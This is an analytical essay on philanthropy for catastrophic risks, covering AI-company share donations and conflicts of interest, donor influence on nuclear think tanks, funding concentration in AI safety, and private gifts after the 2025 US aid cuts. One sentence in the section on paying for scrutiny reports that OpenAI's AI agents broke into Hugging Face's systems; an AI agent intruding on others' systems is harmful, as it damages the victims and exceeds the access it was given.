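The sums spent on the midterms are small compared with the fortunes AI companies have created. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, it had promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, that stake would be worth $75 billion, more than 1,600 times what philanthropists spend on nuclear risk in a year.

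Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may also add 2 per cent of the company's shares to the fund's stake for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the board did so after one such rise, the stake would grow from 5 to 7 per cent and be worth 2.1 times what it was at the start, a larger gain than an ordinary shareholder would make.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026), and many employees have promised shares too. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, and that the company says about half its employees take part in donation matching. In OpenAI's case, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion in October, and appoints its board.

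Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure is a model projection and assumes both companies list their shares. Anthropic has now done so.

No one knows how much would go to catastrophic risks. Five per cent would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the philanthropic money expected for AI risk in 2026. In *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, Dina (2026) expects a large share to go to effective-altruist causes, which also include global health and animal welfare. Anthropic's fund may add little to outside scrutiny of AI, because the company plans to keep its safety research in-house and the example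 it gives of the fund's use is helping workers displaced by AI. Charities are nevertheless preparing to expand.

### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient supports with a $36 million grant. In this case, field-building worked as intended. Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but Stan worries about the next wave of donations, which will depend on the share prices of the companies that groups like Redwood examine.

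Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $5 million a year to a group that tests its models. If the group finds a serious flaw and the share price falls by 1 per cent, the donor loses $10 million, twice the annual grant. Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the loss then reduces the charitable budget and perhaps the testers' next grant.

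The donor may be sincere and still prefer research on distant dangers to an audit of this year's product. The bias could also encourage scrutiny of current products. A donor who owns Anthropic shares could find it easier to fund criticism of OpenAI, because a flaw in OpenAI's models might raise the value of those shares.

The companies and donors have offered some safeguards:

- Anthropic says that its fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving anywhere. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so the law would otherwise allow both. But the legal definition of lobbying is narrow, and the promise leaves room for research and public education on AI policy.
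- Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. He can no longer profit from it personally, though the money available for grants still rises and falls with the shares.
- The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the board lets a charity overrule investors in principle. It also makes the foundation responsible for a company that supplies nearly all its wealth.

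None of these protects a researcher who publishes something damaging. Anthropic has called for independent evaluation of powerful models and for governments to check companies' safety claims. That would help more, because a public body doesn't depend on the companies' share prices. A donor could also sell the shares early, put the proceeds into other investments, and give grantees several years of core support. Neither the donor nor the grantees would then lose money over a damaging finding. But a donor who had sold before 2026 would have much less to give.

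Holding on to shares is also risky, as NTI learned with AOL. The loss might be tolerable if AI shares fell because progress had stalled, since there would be less danger to study. But if a serious accident caused the fall, safety groups would lose their income just as governments began asking them for help.

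## Whether funders bend the experts they pay for

A group that depends on donated shares in AI companies has an obvious reason to be lenient toward such companies. Donors without such shares can also influence experts by backing people who already hold certain views and by funding research on some questions but not others. Grantees may censor themselves to please a donor, or the donor may press them to change a finding.

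Direct pressure is the easiest of these to prove because it leaves traces, such as a draft that changed after the donor read it. Self-censorship leaves none, so researchers have to rely on confidential interviews or compare what the same analysts published before and after a grant began.

A researcher could test whether donors choose the questions by comparing the subjects an institute covers before a large donor arrives and after it leaves. MacArthur's departure from nuclear security was a good opportunity to do this, but nobody seems to have taken it. Influence over hiring is the hardest to test because the researcher would need to know the views of rejected candidates. Asking staff whether they believe what they write doesn't help, because they probably do, and those beliefs may be what attracted the donor.

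### Money from governments and weapons makers

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris looked for these effects in nuclear policy in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks in a University of Pennsylvania ranking, which came to 53 because many were on both lists. They dropped seven that disclosed too little about their funding and one that works only on corruption, leaving 45.

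They then searched the donor lists for two groups with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons: companies that build or maintain the weapons systems, and the 39 governments whose security strategies rely on nuclear deterrence, including every NATO member.

Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 think tanks had such donors. Companies gave to 58 per cent of them, governments to 91 per cent, and both to 56 per cent. Those percentages account for only about 42 of the 45, and the other three may be among the nine think tanks that belong to a government or have formal ties to one.

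For 2018, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington listed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million in funding from 11 companies, while Brookings listed $310,000 to $625,000 from four. RAND received well over $250 million from the US government that year. Open Philanthropy's heavily criticized 2023 grants to RAND came to about 6 per cent of that amount.

In 2020 and 2021 Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants, two for governments, one for a weapons maker and one for a foundation. Direct pressure was rare, but one researcher had resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed its main funder. Another had worked at a think tank that closed when its largest donor, a government under an ally's nuclear protection, suddenly withdrew its money. Self-censorship was much more common, and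 all but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. The weapons maker's grant manager said the company hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests.

Egeland and Pelopidas consider "perspective filtering", donors' choice of which people and questions to fund, more important than either. Brett Heinz, who has studied one think tank's ties to the arms industry, made the same point in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*. He said an institute has little need to censor its staff if it hires only people who already share the censor's opinions.

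The finding that every think tank took such money is less striking than it sounds, because the definition of an interested government is so wide. A grant from Denmark's foreign ministry counts, as does one from a missile manufacturer. Because every think tank took the money, Egeland and Pelopidas had no comparison group. They didn't systematically compare what each institute published with who paid for it, and the donor lists rarely showed whether the money reached anyone working on nuclear weapons. Evidence from nine analysts can show that self-censorship happens, but not how common it is. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a short article about the study, Egeland and Pelopidas say they are not accusing every expert with such funding of biased work.

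In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and think tanks' recommendations on the war in Ukraine, but he didn't try to establish cause. Weapons makers may give to institutes that already want to send more weapons. Such gifts would still be filtering, because they help those institutes grow.

Egeland and Pelopidas left the study of donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons to future research, so their results can't settle whether a foundation like Ploughshares influences its grantees. They do expect the departure of MacArthur, which was one of only two large foundations in the field, to increase the relative influence of governments and arms companies, even if neither gives more money. For example, if a think tank gets half its budget from foundations and half from governments, then loses half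 its foundation money and doesn't replace it, governments will provide two-thirds of its remaining budget.

The Quincy Institute, which opposes a militarised foreign policy, found that over five years the top American foreign policy think tanks had received at least $35 million from defence companies, $110 million from foreign governments and $1.5 billion from the US government (*Think Tank Funding in America*, panel discussion, 2025). The companies' share comes to about $7 million a year for work on all subjects. MacArthur had been giving about $17.5 million a year for nuclear work alone, although much of that went to universities and advocacy groups. Its departure therefore removed a donor that could outspend the arms companies, though no foundation ever came close to matching the government.

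### The "nonproliferation complex"

In *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, then both at Aberystwyth University, put foundations on the same side as the nuclear powers. They describe a network of agencies, think tanks, university centres and campaign groups that work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and name Ford, MacArthur, Carnegie and Ploughshares among its funders.

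Their main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. It was due to expire in 1995 unless members extended it. The Cold War was over, so the other states could have refused to extend it until the nuclear powers began to disarm, or extended it only for a limited period. Instead, members extended it permanently.

Craig and Ruzicka argue that leading experts supported this because, without the treaty, they would have lost their purpose and their claim on donors' money. In an earlier version, *Who's in, who's out?* (2012), they more bluntly described the foundations as close to the political establishment and "averse to backing anything controversial".

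Craig and Ruzicka think the damage went well beyond 1995. In their view, constant alarm about small states' weapons gave the Bush administration a respectable argument for invading Iraq, and the nuclear powers' hypocrisy made other countries cynical about disarmament. Radical ideas also got less attention, including the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that the spread of nuclear weapons could make war rarer, and world government, which they consider the only permanent way to prevent nuclear war between states.

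They offer little evidence that money caused any of this. They mention a Ford grant to the University of Southampton in the early 1980s, where John Simpson later argued that the treaty had to be extended. But they don't identify any analyst who changed a view, or kept quiet, for fear of losing a grant. Simpson may simply have believed that more countries would build bombs if the treaty lapsed.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, though Craig and Ruzicka raise several objections to their own argument. They accept that the network is fairly cheap, keeps attention on nuclear danger and has helped persuade some states not to build weapons. They answer that it makes nuclear weapons permanent by never challenging the nuclear powers. They retreated somewhat on Iraq in a short version for general readers, writing that they did not blame the war on the network and that the invasion might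 have happened without it.

An older exchange in Foreign Policy In Focus, *Getting Realistic About Nonproliferation*, contains a further objection to the charge that nonproliferation experts worry only about countries opposed to the West. Critics of the arms control groups complained that these groups had spent at least as much effort on the possibility that Germany, Japan, Sweden or South Korea might acquire nuclear weapons as on the West's opponents.

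Craig and Ruzicka also claim that no nuclear power in the treaty had moved "even nominally" towards actual disarmament. But Pelopidas, who is no defender of the nuclear order, told the Quincy Institute panel that Russia and the United States dismantled about 80 per cent of their arsenals between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Foundation-funded experts helped design the Nunn–Lugar programme, which paid for part of the dismantling.

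Foundations have also supported controversial positions. Ploughshares opposed new American nuclear weapons and campaigned for the Iran agreement as an alternative to war, and MacArthur later gave $4.3 million to scholars who question deterrence. Craig and Ruzicka are more convincing when they argue that the debate is limited, since even these grants went to people trying to change the policies of existing states, not to replace those states with a world government.

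### One dominant donor or many

Every funder has to choose whom to support, and choosing people who share its goals is not in itself corrupting. A cancer charity doesn't distort medicine by hiring doctors who want to cure cancer. The risk of distortion is greater when people with other views can't find money elsewhere, which is more likely under funder concentration, where a field depends on one or a few donors.

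Concentrated funding has advantages. A dominant donor can be patient. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave the think tank CSET enough money for five years before CSET had published anything. A dominant donor can also see most of the field, so it is less likely to pay two groups for the same report. It has more reason to fund things that help everyone, such as free DNA screening software, because many of the beneficiaries are its own grantees. A group with one large grant also spends less time writing applications.

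The disadvantage is that a dominant donor's mistakes become the field's. If it wrongly decides that a problem doesn't matter, few people will have the time or money to prove it wrong, whereas a small donor can make the same mistake without much harm.

Dependence also makes criticism riskier. Suppose a group thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a critical report will cost it its largest grant. If that grant is 30 per cent of its budget, the expected loss is 1.5 per cent of the budget. If the grant is two-thirds of its budget, the expected loss is about 3.3 per cent, and the group might not survive losing it. The donor may be tolerant of criticism, but the group acts on its own guess. An individual analyst faces a similar problem, because moving to another think tank doesn't help if the same donor funds that one too.

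Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, which studies think tanks, presented the Quincy Institute panel with results from a survey with 297 valid responses from 95 countries. Most think tanks got 30 per cent or less of their money from their largest donor, but one in five got 80 per cent or more from a single donor. The Johns Hopkins biosecurity centre, which got two-thirds of its budget from Open Philanthropy after 2017, was therefore much more dependent on one donor than most.

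There seems to be no public case of a large foundation in this field forcing a grantee to change a finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because the grantees who would know of one have the most to lose by reporting it.

### AI safety as a test

More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving, so any effects of concentrated funding should be visible in that field. In the best-known study of the field's culture, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, humanity's long-term future and the risk of extinction have merged into a single epistemic community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this community sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

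Donors pay for much of this. Ahmed and colleagues write that many grants from the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. They illustrate the process with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and then goes to work at an AI company, without anyone having to censor anything. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that people in a close-knit field that relies heavily on trust and reputation may come to think alike.

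This is what one would expect if donors influence a field through hiring and the choice of questions. But the ideas came before most of the money. Yudkowsky's institute had been working on the dangers of AI since 2005, whereas Berger at Open Philanthropy still had doubts about them in 2014. Experts helped persuade the funder, and its money then helped their view spread. Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community, so they can't show whether it is more closed than others.

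Other research suggests that insularity is common in AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed over 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers were connected mostly to others in their own field, with only fragile links between the two. Many ethics researchers criticise effective altruism, so its donors can't fully explain this insularity. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by the largest technology companies are more insular.

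Companies may have more influence than donors over which questions researchers ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five AI companies with six leading American universities. The companies dominated safety research as measured by citations, and their most influential work was on aligning and testing models before release. Philanthropists could balance this by paying for research on what happens once people use the models.

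None of these studies compares researchers who depend on Coefficient with similar researchers who don't, so it is hard to tell how much of the field's agreement comes from its main donor rather than from shared evidence or from people choosing like-minded colleagues.

### Remedies

Funders and grantees have four main ways to limit the problem. Each works better against some kinds of influence than others.

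| Remedy | Helps most with | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Direct pressure | Who gets hired |
| Core support | Choice of questions | Fear of losing the next grant |
| Several funders per grantee | Self-censorship | Blind spots the funders share |
| Grants to critics | Shared blind spots | Criticism the funder doesn't want to hear |

Egeland and Pelopidas want research institutions to publish every donor and the amount each one gives. Some already go further. Giorgio Monti, a professor of competition law, told ProMarket that his think tank lists the funders of each project and gives sponsors an independence policy before they sign up. Readers can use the project list to check whether the subject of a report paid for it, which they can't do with a list of donors to the whole institute.

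But Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge that disclosure has sometimes had perverse effects, and that journalists seldom pass on the information, as when Ploughshares grantees appeared on NPR. Funders can also misuse disclosure. Michael Hartmann, who worked at the conservative Bradley Foundation for almost 20 years, told the Quincy Institute panel that applicants had to list their other donors. Staff sometimes looked for warning signs in the lists, but they were also reassured when another foundation was already giving, which encourages donors to back the same people.

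Terán Valdez said that the form of funding affects a think tank's independence more than its source does, because short project grants leave staff no time to develop their own ideas. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees supports part of this. The analyst, whose think tank had close ties to its main funder, felt somewhat reassured because the funder could not easily withdraw the money. This suggests that core support works best when it lasts several years and the donor gives long notice before ending it. Open Philanthropy expected its core support to make the Johns Hopkins centre more candid, but has not published a test of whether it did.

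The evidence on whether having several funders protects experts' independence is mixed. One analyst told Egeland and Pelopidas that it increased intellectual freedom. Another said that trying to satisfy donors with conflicting interests reduced the work to a banal consensus. Having several funders also helps less if they decide together. Applicants who succeed with the nuclear consortium led by Carnegie can gain more than one donor, but those who fail may have been turned down by most of the field's large donors at once.

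Some AI funders have paid people to challenge them. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, the Future Fund wrote that its most important judgements about AI had been "inadequately scrutinized by others", and that better judgements could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund collapsed along with FTX. Open Philanthropy then ran a similar contest and awarded $225,000 to six entries in 2023, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. That is just over 0.1 per cent of what it committed to AI safety the following year.

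A reader commenting on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI* asked how the contest had changed the funder's views, which is the right test. One winning entry had argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected AI to transform the economy. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI has since risen steeply, so any doubts the essays raised did not lead it to reduce that spending.

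Paying critics can also be a way to silence them. A former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state told Egeland and Pelopidas that funding potential critics was "a good option" for anyone who didn't want a debate. A foundation could make this less likely by letting an independent panel choose the critics, promising them several years of funding whatever they find, and publishing its response to their work.

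## Whether private money can fill gaps that governments leave

Foundations often justify their influence by pointing to necessary work that governments aren't doing. Whether a donor can help depends largely on why governments aren't doing it.

### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes governments leave a gap because officials haven't thought of the work. The Sloan Foundation, for example, was funding biosecurity before the anthrax attacks made it a federal priority. Donors can fill gaps like this cheaply because they only have to pay people to develop an idea. If the idea is good, a government with a far larger budget may adopt it.

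In other cases officials know what needs doing but can't be seen to do it, or can't do it quickly enough. NTI's pledge to clean up spent fuel at Vinča and the unofficial talks with China both dealt with such problems. A donor's independence and speed help in these cases, and the job may be small or have a clear end.

Governments also stop paying for work they used to do, which is the hardest gap for donors to fill. The work was built on a public budget and may have to continue indefinitely, so a donor who takes it over faces a large bill every year. Showing that the work is possible won't win officials over, because they have already seen it done and decided to stop. Donors also lack a government's authority, so a foundation that hires a former arms control negotiator still can't authorise that person to sign a treaty.

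### Private grants and public budgets

The Department of Energy lists $2.367 billion for nuclear nonproliferation in the 2026 federal budget. Longview estimates that all philanthropic spending on nuclear issues worldwide is about $45 million a year, less than 2 per cent of that amount. If Congress cut the nonproliferation budget by 2 per cent, donors would have to double their nuclear giving to make up the loss.

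The administration has asked for 1 per cent more for nonproliferation in 2027 and 35 per cent more for nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* notes that members of Congress have nevertheless discussed proposed cuts to nonproliferation spending and staff. Those cuts may affect particular programmes, since total nonproliferation funding would rise slightly.

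Public and private spending on biosecurity is harder to compare because governments spread theirs across health, defence and aid budgets. The $30 billion preparedness plan that Congress mostly declined to fund after Covid-19 gives a rough idea of the scale. It was about 200 times what Coefficient Giving, the largest private donor for catastrophic biological risks, committed to biosecurity in the first nine months of 2026.

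The grants can still be useful despite these ratios. Much of the public money pays for equipment and operations, while donors mostly pay for research, training and advocacy. A $200,000 study that improves how a government spends $2 billion may be an excellent grant, but the same $200,000 would hardly matter if the government withdrew the $2 billion.

### The American cuts of 2025

The second Trump administration cut diplomacy and foreign aid suddenly enough to test what donors could replace.

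On 19 February 2025 President Trump ordered the US Institute of Peace, which had supported unofficial exchanges with China, to shrink as far as the law allowed. Michigan Public's *U.S. Institute of Peace staff is laid off, escalating legal battle* (2025) reported in March that nearly all its employees had lost their jobs. A judge blocked the administration's takeover in May, according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge blocks Trump's takeover of U.S. Institute of Peace* (2025). But in June an appeals court let the administration keep control while the administration appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* (2025). The appeals judges thought the institute exercised executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its board.

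The US Institute of Peace had a budget of $55 million the year before, according to *Obama judge says Trump admin's changes at US Institute of Peace*, a report in the conservative outlet Blaze Media. That is more than philanthropists worldwide spend on nuclear risk in a year. Founders Pledge's fund gave about $930,000 to dialogue projects in 2025, less than 2 per cent of the institute's budget. A large AI donor could have afforded the whole budget, which is less than a sixth of what Coefficient committed to AI work in August 2026 alone. But the dispute was about who controlled the institute, so a donor could at most have hired its staff to work somewhere else.

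The State Department also lost arms control specialists. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation that would cut the department's US-based staff by 15 per cent and merge its bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation (Kimball, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, 2025). On 11 July the department laid off about 1,350 people, including nearly 250 foreign service officers (Defense One, *State Department lays off 1,350 employees*, 2025).

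That figure covers the whole department, and it is unclear how many of the 1,350 worked on arms control. The Steady State (2025), a group of former national security officials critical of the cuts, wrote that they had eliminated the office leading efforts to contain nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea. It also warned that nobody with experience would be left to guide American participation in UN disarmament bodies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Garamendi (2025), members of Congress who also criticized the cuts said they had heard that both bureaus had lost expert leaders, and asked who now handled several subjects.

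Donors could afford to keep some of these experts in the field. Twenty specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year, about what the nuclear consortium planned to distribute annually. They could write, teach and join unofficial talks, and a later administration could rehire them. But they would no longer see classified intelligence or speak for the United States. MacArthur's departure had also left fewer private jobs for them.

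Foreign aid was by far the largest loss. The United States gave $64 billion in 2023, the last year with complete figures before the cuts. The administration froze assistance early in 2025 and then closed USAID, its main aid agency. Founders Pledge's *How We’re Amplifying Donor Impact in a Post-USAID Landscape* cited leaked spreadsheets showing that officials had cancelled more than 86 per cent of American aid programmes.

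The effect on preparedness for epidemics is harder to establish. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus. In *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (July 2026), KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the United States had provided money at least as quickly as in earlier outbreaks. KFF said the consequences of eliminating USAID and reorganising the response were unknown.

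By late November the outbreak had killed 6,082 people, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). In *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, Gambino and Nabunya (2026) blame aid cuts along with conflict, weak health services and the lack of an effective vaccine. With so many causes, nobody can yet say how many of the deaths resulted from the cuts. KFF's comparison also gives little information about whether US health departments and hospitals are ready for an outbreak at home.

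### What donors replaced, and for how long

Private emergency funds raised more than $125 million in eight months (Beaty, 2025, *These millennials working in finance and tech were among the donors*, Associated Press). That was about 0.2 per cent of American aid in 2023. Other gifts may have added much more, but foundations and individuals report them later.

Most of the $125 million went to programmes on a list drawn up by current and former USAID staff, some working in their spare time and others after losing their jobs. They called their effort Project Resource Optimization and picked 80 programmes that seemed especially cost-effective. Donors had funded all 80 by September 2025.

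The donors didn't replace the original grants in full. The project's staff asked each organisation to cut its budget to the essentials. Helen Keller Intl, a health charity, had been running a nutrition programme in Nigeria on $7 million a year and proposed a version costing $1.5 million. Other organisations survived partly on earlier general funding. Village Enterprise, an antipoverty charity, got through seven months of uncertainty with help from an unrestricted $7 million gift that the billionaire MacKenzie Scott had made in 2023.

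Founders Pledge and another charity, The Life You Can Save, opened a Rapid Response Fund on 17 February 2025. It raised more than $13.1 million by 31 August, when it stopped taking donations, and made 13 grants to 11 organisations, according to Founders Pledge's *After Raising Over $13 Million for Evidence-Based Charities Amid Foreign Aid Cuts* (2025). The two charities projected that the grants would save more than 4,700 children, at about $2,800 per child.

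This is cheaper than GiveWell's estimate of $3,500 to $5,500 per life for its recommended programmes. The lower figure is only a projection, but a low cost is plausible because many of the programmes already had staff and supplies, and a small grant could keep them running. That opportunity doesn't last. Katrina Sill of Founders Pledge told Devex, a global development news site, that the first surge of donations had waned, which she thought made sense because donors had only a "narrow window before programs shut down".

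MacArthur's response will last longer. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 6 per cent of its assets in both 2025 and 2026. It had budgeted $457 million for 2025 but spent about $647 million, or 7.1 per cent, according to its president's *Transparency for Accountability* (Palfrey 2026). In September 2026 MacArthur extended the 6 per cent minimum to 2027 and 2028, adding about $190 million over the two years. *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (Palfrey 2026) says the foundation will then return to a target of 5.25 per cent.

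The extra $190 million MacArthur spent in 2025 would have paid for its old nuclear programme for more than ten years. Palfrey's examples of what the foundation now supports include the humanities, science and the defence of democracy, but not nuclear security. A higher payout can therefore help charities in general without offsetting any government cuts to work on catastrophic risks. Palfrey says private dollars "cannot replace public funding".

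Foundations could still give much more than they have. Collins and colleagues calculated that 121 of the largest American foundations would have given another $23.4 billion in 2024 if each had paid out 10 per cent of its assets. That is more than a third of American foreign aid in 2023. But charities of every kind would compete for the extra money. A 10 per cent payout would also gradually shrink endowments if foundations' investments kept returning 7.2 per cent a year, their average over the previous five years.

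### Pooling money with governments: CEPI

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was set up to avoid this mismatch of scale. Governments and foundations, including Norway, India, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, launched it in 2017 to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Companies have little reason to develop a vaccine that might never have buyers, and few donors could pay for several candidates at once on their own and accept that most may fail.

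CEPI estimates that its plan for 2027 to 2031 will cost $3.6 billion, or about $720 million a year. It had secured $1.1 billion when it began raising the rest, according to Devex. Some of this was left over from earlier gifts by Gates, Wellcome and other philanthropic backers, and some came from new pledges. In September 2026 Norway promised $106 million and the UK up to $134 million (CEPI, 2026), which together would cover just under a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion. CEPI has also announced support from the European Union and Singapore.

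The coalition's main goal is to have a vaccine ready for approval within 100 days of the discovery of a new threat. The Bundibugyo outbreak has been a hard test of that goal because a vaccine was already licensed against the Zaire type of Ebola, but none against Bundibugyo. CEPI backed five candidate vaccines, and on 30 November researchers gave the first doses in a trial of whether one of them, developed at Oxford University, prevents the disease.

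That was 199 days after Congo declared the outbreak, and the trial still has to show whether the vaccine works. Mark Lucera, CEPI's director of strategy, said in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that CEPI's 100-day target period begins only once scientists have detected and characterised a threat. But scientists had identified this virus by the time Congo declared the outbreak, so CEPI missed its goal by a wide margin.

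CEPI still seems to have made the response faster. In West Africa, nearly a year passed between the first reports of Ebola in March 2014 and the first large efficacy trials of a vaccine. The Oxford vaccine uses the same technology as the Oxford/AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the manufacturer has already made about 620,000 doses. If the trial succeeds, health workers won't have to wait for the first batches. If it fails, those doses will be wasted, a risk a private company might not have taken.

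Most of the named backers of CEPI's Bundibugyo programme are public bodies, including the European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea and Italy. Foundations helped create CEPI as an institution that governments could fund, but they have not replaced government money. CEPI is therefore vulnerable if governments withdraw their funding.

Gavi, a larger partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, shows how much government cuts can matter. The Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* reported that the Trump administration had decided to eliminate US funding for Gavi, and that the UK and Norway had reduced their pledges. Gavi raised a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for 2026 to 2030. The shortfall of about $2.5 billion was as large as the whole sum CEPI set out to raise for its five-year plan.

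### Whether donors excuse governments from paying

Dean Karlan, USAID's chief economist when Trump took office, told Beaty that some donors were rightly reluctant to "clean up a mess that creates a moral hazard problem". He meant that if private donors rescue abandoned programmes, governments may find it easier to abandon others.

Whether this is a good reason to refuse depends on how much a gift affects the government's decision. Suppose the government might restore Helen Keller's original $7 million a year, and a donor is considering funding the smaller version of the programme for $1.5 million. If every dollar does the same amount of good, the gift does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance that the government restores the original budget by more than about 21 percentage points. The threshold is probably higher, because the smaller version keeps the most useful parts of the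 programme.

The emergency gifts probably did not have such a large effect. They replaced too little for officials to claim that aid was continuing as before, and Rubio defended the closure by saying that USAID had achieved little, not that philanthropists would take over. The danger is greater when a donor can pay for the whole job. After NTI helped at Vinča, for example, officials told congressional staff that they needed no new powers or money.

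A donor can reduce this risk by requiring a government to contribute, as Warren Buffett did with the fuel bank. But a matching condition works only if the donor is willing to withhold the money if the government doesn't contribute. That was easier with a uranium reserve nobody urgently needed than it would be with treatment for malnourished children.

### Democratic authority and the freedom to leave

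Collins and colleagues object that large donors decide how to act on public problems while being "accountable to almost no one". They estimate that taxpayers, who have no vote on where the money goes, subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar the wealthiest Americans give to charity.

Toma argues that private funding is a necessary check on governments because their nuclear policies serve narrow national interests, although a nuclear war would affect everyone. She thinks the need is greater because a single leader can often start such a war. Her argument is a good reason to fund independent research and criticism, which elected officials remain free to reject. It is less persuasive when donors carry out policy themselves, since a rich person's view of humanity's interests isn't democratic either.

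The aid cuts don't fit either argument neatly. American voters elected an administration that cut foreign aid, but it did not forbid private citizens to spend their own money abroad. The people who lost treatment had no vote in American elections. Donors who paid for some of that treatment overrode nobody's right to decide, except perhaps that of the countries where the programmes ran. CEPI has a stronger claim to authority than a single foundation because governments choose to fund it. Congo's regulator and research institute approved and jointly led the Ebola trial.

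Private donors can also leave whenever they like, as MacArthur did in nuclear security. Governments are not always more dependable. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees about three years to prepare, while the United States froze foreign aid overnight. Unlike a foundation's grantees, voters can at least replace the people in charge and elect a government that will restore a programme. But by then the staff may have found other jobs, and the new government would have to rebuild the programme, not just fund it again.

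Supporters of private funding reply that a donor doesn't need to stay if a government takes over, as the United States did with uranium removals after Vinča. A private trial can show that a method works, or give officials a chance to try something without defending it in public. The argument is much weaker for programmes a government has already run and then closed. USAID had decades of experience with its programmes, so a few more years of privately funded results would probably not have changed the administration's mind.

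However, a different government may be willing to take over. For its last grant, the Rapid Response Fund joined a new Founders Pledge fund in giving $1.9 million to the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The money pays for experts to help health ministries in ten African countries revise their budgets after the American cuts. In an interview, *Philanthropy’s Evolving Role in Global Development with Katrina Sill* (Collinson, 2025), Sill said that some of these ministries had lost more than 10 per cent of their budgets. She estimated that moving even 1 per cent of a health ministry's budget to more effective programmes could save thousands of lives a year.

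Founders Pledge expects each dollar of the grant to influence hundreds of dollars of government spending. That would be extraordinary leverage, but "influence" can include money the ministries would have spent well anyway. A better test will be whether the ministries move money into services such as childhood immunisation and keep it there after the experts leave. If they do, the grant will have reduced a gap that was too expensive for donors to one they could afford to fill.
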